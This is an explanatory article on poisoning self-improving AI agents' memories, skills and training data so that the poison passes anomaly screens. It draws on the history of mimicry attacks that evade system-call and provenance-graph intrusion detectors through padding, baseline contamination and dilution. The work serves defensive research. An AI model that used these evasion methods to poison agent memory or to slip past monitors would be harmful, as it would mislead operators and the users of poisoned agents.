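# Why anomaly screening of agent experience may fail against in-distribution poisoning

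## What is anomaly screening of agent experience, and when is poison "in-distribution"?

A self-improving agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a search engine or an order database, and handles later tasks differently because of earlier ones. Agent experience is whatever the agent stores from past work and later learns from or consults. It includes trajectories (the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one task), tool traces (logs of the agent's tool calls and what they returned), memory entries (text the agent may retrieve in a later task) and skills (reusable procedures distilled from past trajectories). The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record toward self-improvement only when it takes part in a cycle of update and reuse. Similarly, a harmful record has no effect until the agent reuses it.

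Much of this material comes from strangers, some of them hostile. One defence is an anomaly screen, a filter that learns what normal experience looks like and rejects what departs from it. An attacker can respond by making harmful experience look normal. Computer-security researchers call this a mimicry attack and have studied it for more than two decades. Can an anomaly screen keep harmful experience out of an agent when the attacker knows the screen and designs the poison to pass it? Where it can't, which defences still work against that attacker?

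### Three routes from experience to behaviour

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from business tasks, describes an agent's output y as a draw from P(y | C, θ), where C is the context (the prompt and any other input that affects the answer) and θ is the model's weights. Memories and skills change C, while fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, changes θ.

A customer-service agent at an online shop might chat with customers, look up orders, read manufacturers' help pages and issue refunds or replacements. *WISE-Flow* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the log of such an agent as an ordered stream of events. Each event has a source (user, assistant or environment) and content, which may be a message, a tool call, a tool's output or an error code. The paper uses the whole stream because many service failures are errors in the order of the steps, which the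 dialogue alone does not reveal.

Retrieval is the shortest route from an agent's past experience to its later behaviour. After a task the agent writes a note, perhaps that a certain manufacturer replaces faulty lids without a receipt. When another customer writes in, software turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts, and copies the nearest notes into the agent's context. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which a note gets written. Some input may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The operator's standing instructions may tell it to save whatever seems relevant. The system may summarise a session when the context fills up or the session ends, or the agent may judge that a finished task is worth saving as a procedure. The input determines the note's content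 only when it explicitly tells the agent what to remember; in the other three cases the model decides what to keep. Some products can also revise the notes later. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and updates the memory, either automatically or after a developer has reviewed the changes.

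Distillation turns many trajectories into one instruction. Zhou and colleagues sort the trajectories for a task into clean successes, successes that recovered from an error, and failures. They pair a clean success with a trajectory that went wrong somewhere. A language model then drafts a workflow from the contrast and checks every step against the trajectories before the workflow enters a library. In *Teaching Agents to Teach Themselves*, Kang and Mikolajczyk (2026) similarly mine a support-ticket agent's own runs, with five logged attempts at each task. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an IBM system that extracts one to three short lessons per episode, merges them into guidelines and records how many lessons support each guideline. The paper notes that this count measures recurrence, not correctness. One customer who staged a problem ten times would raise the count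 as much as ten customers who each met that problem once.

Fine-tuning builds the experience into the model's weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses to its Composer model into reward signals and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes collecting trajectories during normal use and training on a server without access to the users' environments. A defender on that server could not go back to the web page the agent read.

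The routes can also combine. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on stored experience, then removes records from retrieval once the updated model passes a test without them. If an operator deletes a bad memory entry after the model has trained on it, the deletion does not change the weights.

### Where an outsider gets in, and where a screen could sit

Dash and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot read or edit the memory, alter the operator's instructions or pose as the user. This attacker can only influence the web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent reads while it works. For the shop's agent, this could mean a forged help page, or a tool output containing a field that an outside seller filled in. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a legitimate but untrusted user whose sessions flow into a shared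 pool of trajectories. If the shop pools its sessions, every customer is in that position. In both cases the agent, or the model that distils its experience, writes to the store on the basis of what the outsider supplied, and the outsider's claim becomes the agent's own memory or procedure.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) stresses that poison can be inserted long before it is activated, and in a different component. A screen that runs when experience is stored may therefore have no harmful act to examine, only a text or log that will contribute to one later.

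A screen could sit at several points. The earliest is just before a memory write, where, according to Dash and colleagues, agents typically have no check at all. For skills, Chen and colleagues give a formula that shows the place:

S(t+1) = S(t) ⊕ E(F(T(t)), S(t))

T is the pool of trajectories, F is a filter or router, E is the language model that writes skills, S is the bank of skills, and ⊕ merges an update into the bank. An anomaly screen would go at F. Chen and colleagues describe one such system with optional quality checks, which evaluate sessions and candidate skills but not whether their source is trustworthy. The developer's review step in Anthropic's dreaming would be another natural place for a screen.

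An operator could run the screen before fine-tuning, alongside the rule that selects training data. In ENGRAM, that rule admits a skill when the model has shown sufficient mastery over enough records, or when the store holds enough successful demonstrations by a stronger "teacher" model. The rule tests usefulness. Each ENGRAM record also includes its outcome and its provenance (where it came from), so the screen could check more than the text. An operator could also screen entries as the agent retrieves them, or scan the whole store from time to time.

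### The parts of an anomaly screen

An anomaly screen compares each item with a baseline, which is a sample or model of normal behaviour. It measures certain properties of the item, called features, scores how unusual they are, and rejects the item if the score reaches a threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines anomalies as items with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal items and τ is a small threshold. For most real processes p⁺ is unknown, so the screen has to estimate it, or a substitute for it, from the baseline.

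*MEMSAD* (2026), a screen for agent memory, has all the parts in plain view. Its baseline is a reference collection of benign entries. Its features are embeddings. The score of a candidate entry is its highest cosine similarity (a measure of closeness between embeddings) to any recent query, and the screen flags the entry if

score > μ + κσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign entries' scores and κ sets the strictness. With invented numbers: if benign entries average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08 and κ is 2, the threshold is 0.66. The screen flags an entry at 0.70 and accepts one at 0.64. What counts as suspicious is being too close to the queries, because an attacker wants the agent to retrieve the entry and so has a reason to place it near what customers ask. "Unusual" need not mean far away from everything else.

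A screen's true-positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign items it flags. For a fixed score, a stricter threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) explain that a missed attack reaches the system, while a false alarm denies the system something legitimate. For a learning agent, false alarms can also harm learning, since the odd case the screen throws out may be the one the agent most needed to learn from. The *Unifying Review* distinguishes an anomaly in the narrow sense, which comes from a different process than normal data, from a rare normal item and from a novelty, which appears when normality itself shifts. At the shop, these might be, respectively, a poisoned note, a strange but honest complaint, and the first question about a new product.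 All three have low probability under the old baseline, and according to the review, the methods for detecting them are essentially the same.

Choosing the threshold also requires a guess about the base rate, the share of screened items that are poisoned. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries anomaly detectors as a filter before training. It sets the cutoff to flag 2% of examples because its mixture held 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 benign ones. An operator outside a laboratory does not know what share of the examples is poisoned.

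Unlike an anomaly screen, a filter for known attack wording models attacks and accepts whatever does not resemble one. It can catch a web page that orders the agent to remember something. Dash and colleagues call such attacks strong-signal, because the raw text contains explicit markers. Weak-signal attacks have no such markers. The text reads like an ordinary fact, policy or past case, and the agent stores it because it seems worth storing. An anomaly screen can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but only if the harmful text looks different from routine experience.

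An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, targets that dependence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "white-box" for attacks that assume full knowledge of the machine-learning system. Barreno and colleagues make a somewhat weaker assumption, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data. They defend this assumption as customary in security research, where overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one.

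### Normal to one screen, abnormal to another

In-distribution poison is harmful experience that a screen cannot distinguish from benign experience using the features it computes. Whether poison is in-distribution therefore depends on the screen. A screen computes features φ(x) from each item x. If a poisoned item x and a benign item x′ have the same features, φ(x) = φ(x′), then any score computed from those features is the same for both, and any threshold accepts both or rejects both. A larger baseline or a better statistical model does not change this. In practice, the features need not match exactly. The poison only has to fall where benign items are common, so that a threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject a lot of benign experience. Poison that passes a lax threshold where benign items are rare is a lesser problem, because the operator can tighten the threshold without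 rejecting many more benign items.

Barreno and colleagues give an example from spam filtering. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" is a sales pitch, while "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" is closer to a warning. Both use the same words, so a filter that checks only which words occur can't tell them apart, though any reader can do so immediately.

Agent logs raise the same difficulty. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose features record which operations an agent performs but not their contents. An agent that recalls a project deadline and emails it to its team performs a recall and then a send, and so does an agent that a poisoned memory has induced to leak data. The two differ only in the recipient's address, which the features exclude by design.

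Suppose a forged help page has left the shop's agent with a note that replacements for one brand go to the address on the claim form, with no check against the original order. The note uses ordinary vocabulary, its embedding lies among those of dozens of other shipping notes, and the operation log shows a claim lookup followed by a shipment, as on any working day. A screen that compares the delivery address with the order would find a mismatch, and one that checks provenance would find that the shipping rule came from an outside web page. Whether either finding is abnormal still depends on the baseline. If many customers send replacements to a relative, or if the agent routinely learns shipping rules from manufacturers' sites, the note is normal on those features too. An extra feature helps only to the extent that benign experience follows a consistent pattern on it.

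Even without any loss of information, the choice of representation can decide what stands out. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove this for screens that score continuous data by probability density. When an invertible function f re-expresses the data, the density at each point changes by a factor that depends on how much f stretches the space there:

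density of f(x) = density of x ÷ |f′(x)| (in one dimension)

If a feature x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, an item at 0.05 has density 0.1 and an item at 1 has density 2, so the first looks twenty times rarer. Recording x² instead loses no information, because the square root recovers x, but the new density is 2x ÷ 2x = 1 everywhere and neither item stands out. Le Lan and Dinh show how to construct a re-expression that gives the points any density ranking one likes. They conclude that the designer has to bring in prior knowledge of what should count as an anomaly, since the data do not supply it. Raw text is not continuous, so their theorem does not cover every screen for agent experience, but it does bear on those that estimate densities over embeddings.

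### Evading a screen and corrupting its baseline

An attacker can shape the poison to pass the existing screen or change what the screen treats as normal. Barreno and colleagues call the first an exploratory attack and the second a causative one; NIST's corresponding terms are evasion, which happens after deployment, and poisoning, which happens during training. With self-improving agents, both terms can apply to the same trajectory, because the agent and the screen can each learn from it. A harmful trajectory that passes a fixed screen and enters a fine-tuning set evades the screen and poisons the agent. If the screen then adds the trajectory to its own baseline, the trajectory poisons the screen too.

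The *Unifying Review* models a contaminated baseline as a sample from (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, a mixture of normal data P⁺ and anomalies P⁻ in which η is the anomalous share. The larger η is, the more the boundary of "normal" shifts to include the anomalies. This could happen to the repair mechanism in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which scores every stored record and flags those more than a set number of standard deviations below the mean. It recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the stored records each round. As an invented example, suppose that benign records average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, that the cutoff is two standard deviations, and that every poisoned record scores 0.60. Against benign records alone, the threshold is 0.70 and the mechanism would flag the poison. Once poisoned records make up a fifth of the store, the mean is 0.76, the standard deviation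 is about 0.092, and the threshold is about 0.58, so the mechanism accepts them. This example does not test the mechanism, which also keeps a running suspicion score for each record, though that score decays in every round in which the record is not flagged.

MEMSAD calibrates against a separate benign collection, so accepted poison shifts its mean and deviation only if someone adds it to that collection. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. When the shop releases a new product, benign experience starts to look anomalous, and the operator has to refresh the baseline with recent material, some of it written by strangers.

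## How did attackers make intrusions look normal to system-call monitors?

The longest record of attackers evading a baseline concerns monitors of ordinary computer programs. To open a file, send data over a network or start another program, a running program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. The ordered list of a program's calls is its trace, the counterpart of an agent's tool trace. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed learning a program's normal trace and treating departures from it as signs of a break-in. They reasoned that a program's code rarely changes, so its calls occur in much the same local order from run to run. An intruder who makes the program do something new will probably disturb that order.

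### Windows of six calls

The detector builds a baseline by sliding a window of fixed length, usually six calls, along traces from a period without attacks and storing every pattern that appears. It then slides the same window along new traces and counts the patterns that are not in the baseline. It ignores each call's arguments, such as the name of the file to open, and the call's result, such as an error code. A request to open a public file and a request to open the password file therefore count as the same event.

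The 1996 version stored pairs of calls and the distance between them. Its successor, stide, stores whole windows and accepts only exact matches. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, gathered normal traces both by exercising as many of a program's normal modes as possible and by recording live use. Another descendant, pH, runs inside the Linux kernel, uses pairs again, and slows the program down when it detects anomalies. It delays each call by 2ᵐ time units, where m is the number of mismatched windows in the last 128 calls. One mismatch adds a delay of two units, which nobody notices, and twenty add about a million. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reports that real attacks tend to produce delays of hours or days. Most network connections time out well before that.

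In an encouraging early study from 1996, Forrest and colleagues sent sendmail, a mail program, 112 test messages chosen to cover its normal variations. The messages produced more than 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 stored pairs, and virtually no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls or so. The team then ran four known attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program. With windows of six, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the patterns in the attack traces were abnormal. The study gives no real false-positive rate, because the team had added every mismatch from its normal messages to the baseline. The team also made no attempt to hide the attacks. It expected to miss intrusions that neither trigger an unusual error nor run new code, and intruders who log in with someone else's account, because both would leave normal traces.

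### When a stealthy attack exists

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, considered an intruder who knows how the detector works and roughly what its baseline contains. They define two sets of traces:

A = the traces that the detector accepts without an alarm

M = the traces that achieve the attacker's goal

A mimicry attack is possible exactly when A ∩ M is not empty, meaning that at least one trace does the harm without raising an alarm. Detectors that score traces by probability face a statistical version of the same overlap. The genuine program need not be able to produce such a trace, because the detector accepts anything made of familiar windows and an intruder who controls the program can issue the trace directly.

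M is large mainly because of semantic no-ops, actions added only for appearance. An intruder can insert a call and ignore its result, or make a call that is bound to fail, such as a request to open a file that does not exist. The detector logs the call but not the failure. Wagner and Soto found only six Linux calls that an attacker might be unable to neutralise in this way, and four of those would usually do an attack no harm. If N is the set of usable no-ops and the attack needs the calls M₁ to Mₙ in that order, then

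M = N\* M₁ N\* M₂ N\* … N\* Mₙ N\*

where N\* stands for any number of no-ops, including none. An attacker can enlarge M further by reordering calls or replacing one with an equivalent.

Suppose a detector checks system calls in windows of two. It was trained on a program that reads and rewrites files in a loop, so its baseline contains four pairs: open-read, read-write, write-close and close-open. An intruder takes control just after a close and wants to open a file and write to it. Calling open and then write raises an alarm because open-write is not in the baseline. The intruder can avoid the alarm by inserting a read that the attack doesn't need. The sequence open, read, write passes because close-open, open-read and read-write are all in the baseline.

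Nobody could find such traces by testing every member of M, because padding has no maximum length and M is therefore infinite. Finite automata solve this problem. A finite automaton is a diagram of states in which each call moves the machine along an arrow from one state to another. With windows of two, the toy detector needs to remember only the last call, so it has four ordinary states plus one for "alarm". The attack has three states of its own: nothing done, file opened, file written. Pairing the detector's ordinary states with the attack's gives twelve combinations, and A ∩ M is non-empty if a path of arrows leads from the starting combination to one in which the intruder has written the file. Here the path is:

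(close, nothing done) → (open, file opened) → (read, file opened) → (write, file written)

Because the diagram is finite, the search always ends, either with a path, which is the attack, or with proof that no trace in M gets through. With windows of six, the detector must store the last five calls. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, this gave the detector a few thousand states and produced a few tens of thousands of combinations, which their program searched in under a second. They extend the method to detectors that tolerate a few mismatches by adding a counter to each state. Tolerating mismatches reduces false alarms but also enlarges A.

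No window length will flag the trace in the toy case, because the program itself performs open, read, write on every loop and only the file name distinguishes the attack from ordinary work. Longer windows do help when the attacker splices together pieces of normal behaviour that never occur together. Suppose another program sometimes performs open, read, close and sometimes receive, read, write. It never performs open, read, write, but both pairs of adjacent calls in that sequence are familiar, so a monitor with a window of two calls accepts the trace, while one with a window of three rejects it.

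### The experiment on pH

Wagner and Soto tested pH because it was the only working detector of this type whose source code they could obtain. They trained it for two days on an FTP server, a program that transfers files over a network, while the server handled hundreds of large downloads. They then picked a ready-made attack script more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it.

The script made fifteen calls, but they could merge nine of them into one, leaving seven. They built the automaton for those seven calls, allowing unlimited padding between them, and searched for a sequence the detector would accept. They found none. No path through the baseline reached three of the seven calls, so padding could not hide the attack as it was originally written.

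Wagner and Soto then changed the attacker's goal. Two of the three unreachable calls served only to give the intruder an interactive command line, and the third made a directory when an existing one would do. A single prepared action might serve an intruder just as well, and they chose to create a hidden administrator account. That took eight calls, all reachable. After a few hours of work with the search program, they had a sequence that passed with zero mismatches. In their 2008 retrospective, Forrest and colleagues count 128 no-ops around the eight calls. pH tolerates some mismatches, but the sequence used none, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it.

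An empty intersection therefore protects only against the attacks included in M. For a general guarantee, a defender would have to describe every outcome worth preventing and every way of causing it, which was already difficult for a file server.

Wagner and Soto acknowledge that they tested only one exploit, one vulnerable program, one system configuration and one detector. They checked the final sequence against the baseline with stide, which is stricter than pH, but never built it into a working exploit or ran it against a protected machine. They also did not test how well an outsider can predict a target's baseline, or how many vulnerabilities allow such a long sequence. By their own account, the experiment shows that a risk exists but not how large it is. The set-up may have favoured the defender, because a server that also handled uploads would presumably have a larger baseline, with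 more paths for an attacker to use.

### Blind spots in stide

In the same year, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, they first identified what a detector cannot register and then altered common attacks to exploit that weakness. Tan and Maxion had already described one such weakness in *Why 6?*, which set out to explain why stide needed windows of at least six calls to detect every attack in its creators' data.

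Tan and Maxion's explanation relies on minimal foreign sequences, which never occur in the training data although every shorter piece of them does. In the splicing example above, open, read, write is one of length three. Tan and Maxion generated a million synthetic events as training data, inserted minimal foreign sequences of lengths two to nine into test streams, and ran stide with windows from two to fifteen. Stide detected a sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. In the original data, the shortest foreign sequence in one attack trace had length six. The number six came from that trace and is not a property of attacks in general, so an attacker who can stretch the foreign part of a trace beyond the window will get past stide.

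A second detector, which estimated the probability of each event from the events before it, caught all the inserted sequences at every window length. But Tan and Maxion had built the sequences from rare pieces, which this kind of detector detects well. An attacker who could freely choose no-ops would prefer common ones, which this experiment did not test.

A longer window forces the attacker to find longer stretches of normal behaviour that include the calls the attack needs. But Forrest and colleagues note in the retrospective that shorter windows give the defender a more compact baseline, faster learning and less work per call.

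### Checking arguments and return addresses

After their experiment, Wagner and Soto advised designers to record which calls fail, monitor arguments, and keep the baseline as small and precise as possible. Each measure would leave the attacker fewer options.

System-call arguments were the most obvious gap. If a detector ignores them, an intruder may need no padding and can simply wait until the program is about to open a file, then substitute a different file name. The 2008 retrospective by Forrest and colleagues treats this as an extension of mimicry and cites work showing that real vulnerabilities permit it. It also describes a detector by Kruegel and colleagues that ignores the order of calls and models only their arguments, using string length, the mix of characters, grammar and, where only a few values occur, a list of the permitted ones.

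Such a check makes an odd file name suspicious in itself. It should also make padding harder, because many of Wagner and Soto's no-ops work by passing an invalid argument. The attacker now needs no-ops with ordinary arguments and a harmful act whose arguments fall within the normal range. Kruegel and colleagues reported low overhead for checking arguments alone, but another system that checked call order ran four to ten times more slowly once it also checked arguments.

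Other researchers designed monitors that also checked where in the program each system call came from. When one function calls another, the program stores a return address in memory, which is the address where it should resume. When the program makes a system call, the list of these addresses shows the chain of functions that led to it. An intruder's injected code does not belong to any legitimate chain, so a monitor that reads the list should detect it.

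In 2004, Gao, Reiter and Song showed in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* that an intruder can forge the list of return addresses, because it sits in memory that the intruder can overwrite. Forging it is awkward because the program uses the same addresses to decide where to go next. After each disguised call, control passes back to the legitimate code and the intruder has to regain it. Gao and colleagues managed this against their own versions of two detectors and against an implementation by the inventors of the return-address check. They attacked a very small program that they had written with a convenient flaw, so the demonstration shows that forgery is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work on real software.

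Gao and colleagues also measured how much checking return addresses hinders an attacker who can forge them. For four configurations of FTP and web servers, they trained models on four to nine million calls and searched exhaustively for the shortest undetected sequence containing a common attack. On one web server, the attack needed 28 calls when the model used return addresses and remembered only one previous call. When the model remembered two or more, no undetected sequence existed. On one of the FTP servers, the forged addresses alone took up a few kilobytes in some configurations, and many vulnerabilities leave an intruder less space than that. The check added less than 6% to running time in a test that compiled the Linux kernel. So checking return addresses may still be worthwhile when an attacker can forge them, because it lengthens some attacks and rules out others. The impossibility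 result again holds for one particular M, the calls that Gao and colleagues had specified.

One suggested defense is to move a program's functions to random places in memory, so that an intruder would not know which addresses to forge. This adds a step for the attacker, but injected code could still scan the memory and read the addresses.

In *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) automated a hard step for attackers, regaining control after each system call. They used symbolic execution, which follows a program's code with unknowns in place of actual values, to work out what must change in memory so that the program returns control to the intruder. This made detectors that checked return addresses vulnerable to traditional mimicry attacks again.

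The attack in *A Practical Mimicry Attack Against Powerful System-Call Monitors* (Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson, 2008) adds no system calls. The intruder stays inside the program and alters the data that the program reads and writes during its normal work. The calls, their order and nearly all their arguments remain the program's own, so even a monitor that modelled these perfectly would have nothing to flag. The intruder can steal or falsify data passing through the program, but cannot get an administrator's command line this way.

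Wagner and Soto had already described the extreme case, in which a compromised mail program silently changes "is" to "isn't" in some of a chief executive's emails. They thought a detector could do little about it, but were reassured that an intruder who makes no system calls can do only limited damage to the rest of the machine. That reassurance does not apply to agents that learn from text, because an altered sentence in a stored note can be the whole attack and needs no unusual operation.

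### Baselines taken from the program's code

Some researchers derived the baseline from the program's code instead of learning it from observed behaviour. As Forrest and colleagues explain in the retrospective, this guarantees zero false alarms, because the model includes everything the program can legitimately do. It also leaves no training data for an attacker to contaminate. Injected code still has to follow paths that exist in the program. But the model accepts paths that a learned baseline would reject because nobody normally uses them, such as debugging access that an administrator forgot to switch off.

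The tradeoff matters for agents because their baselines are fully subject to the contamination problem. If an agent follows a fixed workflow, a designer could list the permitted orders of tool calls in advance. But when a language model chooses each step, the agent's code doesn't contain such a list.

### The same contest over network traffic

Some detectors watch a network instead of a program. PAYL, a well-known one, learns how often each byte value occurs in the packets that a server normally receives, and flags packets with an unusual mix. Attackers already re-encoded their code so that no two copies looked alike, which defeated filters for known attacks but did not make the code look normal. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) showed, using PAYL, that attackers could choose the encoding and padding so that the byte frequencies matched those of the target's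 own traffic.

A detector that counts bytes ignores their order, as Barreno and colleagues' spam filter does with words, so an attacker can hide an attack in that order. Blending still requires more than ordinary re-encoding, because the attacker has to observe some of the target's normal traffic, estimate the detector's baseline from it, and fit the attack, its decoder and the padding into packets of normal length. Later detectors modelled longer runs of bytes and randomised the model, so even an attacker who knew the local traffic well could not be sure what to match.

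### Obstacles that remained for the attacker

Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder gains control of the program without leaving any mark on the trace, which is often untrue. The 2008 retrospective by Forrest and colleagues cites later work in which the break-in phase, or "preamble", produced anomalies. During this phase the intruder lacks full control and can't choose the calls freely, and padding added afterwards can't hide the anomalies. A defender who watches for the break-in may therefore catch an attack even if the rest of it is perfectly disguised.

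The outsider whom Dash and colleagues consider poisons an agent's experience without breaking in, because the agent opens the forged help page as part of its job. But this outsider has less control over what follows than Wagner and Soto's intruder, who chooses each system call in the trace. The poisoner can only supply text and hope the model acts on it as intended.

The two sides also disagreed about how much an attacker can know about the baseline. Wagner and Soto expected machines with the same software and configuration to have similar baselines, so an attacker could study several such machines and use only the patterns they all share. Forrest and colleagues replied in the retrospective that baselines also depend on how the software is used. For one printing program, only 29% of the sequences in MIT's baseline also occurred in the University of New Mexico's. If an attacker built a disguise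 of more than a hundred calls for one site, it would probably fail at the other.

Their other measurement, which compared the same programs on three machines running the same operating system version, is more favorable to the attacker. The baselines differed in 22–25% of their pairs, so roughly three quarters were common to both. Pairs are more likely to be shared than whole windows, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures. It matters more to the attacker whether the shared part contains a complete path to the goal, and Forrest and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had thoroughly investigated how far such diversity defeats mimicry in practice.

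By then they accepted that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor if the monitor is the only defence. Primary Response, the commercial product that Sana Security built on their method, had more than one layer of defence. One layer blocked all forms of code injection, which padded attacks depend on. Another blocked anomalous calls that manipulate files and profiled the arguments of file-related calls. An attacker had to find a flaw that works without injected code and do the damage through file operations that looked ordinary in both their order and their arguments.

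## Did monitors that see more of the system stop these attacks?

A window of six system calls doesn't show how a program was started. Later monitors record that history in a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network connections, and whose edges are events, such as a process reading a file or starting another process. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) argued that these graphs make a detector harder to fool because they preserve dependencies between events that are far apart, which allows causal reasoning about a break-in.

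Semantic no-ops that blended into a list of system calls should remain suspicious in a graph. Suppose a malicious advertisement gives an intruder control of a web browser. The browser writes a new program to disk and starts it with administrator rights, and the program connects to the intruder's server. In the graph, these events form a chain that leads back to the advertisement. If the intruder adds no-ops, perhaps by having the program load a hundred ordinary websites, those connections join the same chain, and anyone who traced one backward would find the break-in.

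### How a fixed-length summary loses the link

In practice, detectors don't trace every event back to its origin. A single machine can produce millions of events, so the detectors compress the graph first. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, describe the general design as three nested functions, with an alarm when

D(E(N(G))) ≥ α

N cuts the graph G into small pieces, E turns the pieces into an embedding of fixed length, and D measures how far that embedding is from the nearest benign one. α is the alarm threshold.

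Cutting the graph into pieces already breaks the causal chain, because each piece covers only a few steps. The well-known detector Unicorn covers at most three steps from each node, and ProvDetector splits paths after ten. An intruder can start a chain of processes longer than the detector's limit and behave normally at the far end, where the pieces are the same as those from benign activity. Goyal and colleagues knew of no detector of this kind that avoids the problem.

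Averaging then dilutes whatever remains suspicious. In a simplified model, an attack consists of m pieces whose average embedding is at distance d from the centre of benign activity, and the intruder adds n pieces whose average is exactly at the centre. The new distance is

d × m ÷ (m + n)

which falls below a threshold τ once n exceeds m(d/τ − 1). With invented numbers, an attack of 1,000 pieces at distance 1 needs just over 9,000 benign pieces to get under a threshold of 0.1, and just over 19,000 to get under 0.05. A stricter threshold makes the disguise more expensive but never impossible, and every harmful piece is still in the graph.

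The detector StreamSpot adds up the pieces of the graph and keeps only the sign of each total. Another detector, Unicorn, compares how often each kind of piece appears and repeats the comparison as the graph grows, so the intruder has to keep the mix normal throughout the attack.

ProvDetector avoids averaging by keeping only the 20 rarest paths in the graph, where an attack would normally appear. But it learned its baseline from the rarest paths of benign graphs, so it accepts some rare paths as normal. An intruder can repeat one of these until its copies fill most of the sample. ProvDetector raises an alarm when at least three of the 20 paths fit no benign cluster, and 18 copies of an accepted path leave room for only two others, too few to trigger it.

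A screen for agent experience could repeat the averaging mistake if it combined the embeddings of all the steps in a trajectory into one. A customer could then dilute a harmful step by surrounding it with routine questions about delivery.

### Five detectors, two datasets

Goyal and colleagues attacked StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, and a path-scoring detector called Pagoda. They also attacked their own autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct benign graphs. They rebuilt ProvDetector because its code was closed and Pagoda because its supporting software no longer ran. The intruder in their attacks could read the machine's logs but could only add activity, and only through processes it already controlled. It also had to keep every step of the original attack.

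One dataset, published with StreamSpot, contains 100 recordings of an attack through a browser flaw. The team trained the detectors for this dataset on a single benign activity, browsing the CNN website. The other dataset came from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had hired professional attackers to break into machines during ordinary use. The team took one intrusion from it, along with the activity of the whole system around that intrusion.

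The disguises evaded every detector on every one of more than 100 attack graphs. That covers many design choices but few attacks, since 100 of the graphs record the same one. The results for Pagoda and the autoencoder also come only from the StreamSpot data. For the other three detectors, the disguises needed the following numbers of added edges:

| Detector | Browsing baseline: edges added | Share of an average benign graph | Whole-system baseline: edges added | Share of benign activity |
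|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 250,000 to 300,000 | 85% or more | 80,000 | under 2% |
| Unicorn | from 40,000 | 13.6% | 80,000 | under 2% |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 3% | 10,000 | 0.2% |

Adding a quarter of a million events brought the attack graph up to normal size, so counting events would not have exposed it. In the StreamSpot data, the average benign graph had 295,000 edges and the average attack graph only 28,000. ProvDetector was the easiest to evade because it always examines the same number of paths. Goyal and colleagues predict that evading it would take the same effort even if the graph covered months or years of activity.

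Running several detectors together did not stop the attack either. On the DARPA data, a disguise made for ProvDetector failed against StreamSpot and Unicorn, and disguises made for those two failed against ProvDetector. Combining the disguises in one order also failed, because the paths added for ProvDetector registered as anomalous in the other two. Combining them in the opposite order evaded all three. The intruder had to plan for the detectors jointly, which is some extra work, but the detectors had no shared way of linking the padding to the break-in.

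A generic attack did much worse than the team's own method. The team ran RL-S2V, a reinforcement-learning program for fooling graph classifiers, against StreamSpot, the fastest detector to query, for seven days in each of several configurations, and it never succeeded. RL-S2V's designers had tested it on single-edge changes. With its default settings, it would have needed about 10,000 gigabytes of memory to explore changes of 100,000 edges. The team's own method produced an attempt in under two seconds. A defender who had tried only RL-S2V would have concluded that StreamSpot was robust.

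### What made evasion more expensive

The table suggests that a narrow baseline is harder to imitate. Hiding an attack from StreamSpot took additions equal to at least 85% of a benign graph when the baseline covered browsing one website, but under 2% when it covered everything a machine did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that varied activity leads a detector to set looser boundaries for normal behavior, which corresponds to a larger τ in the formula above.

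But the 85% was partly due to a clumsy attack, since the first disguise copied benign pieces in the order they appeared in the logs. When the team matched the normal frequencies instead, the number of edges needed to evade StreamSpot on the browsing data fell to 40,000, or 13.6%. That is still about eight times the share needed on the whole system, but half as many edges in absolute terms. These results are reasonable evidence that a narrow baseline forces an intruder to add more relative to ordinary activity. However, the two datasets also contain different attacks and benign graphs of very different sizes, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from diversity alone.

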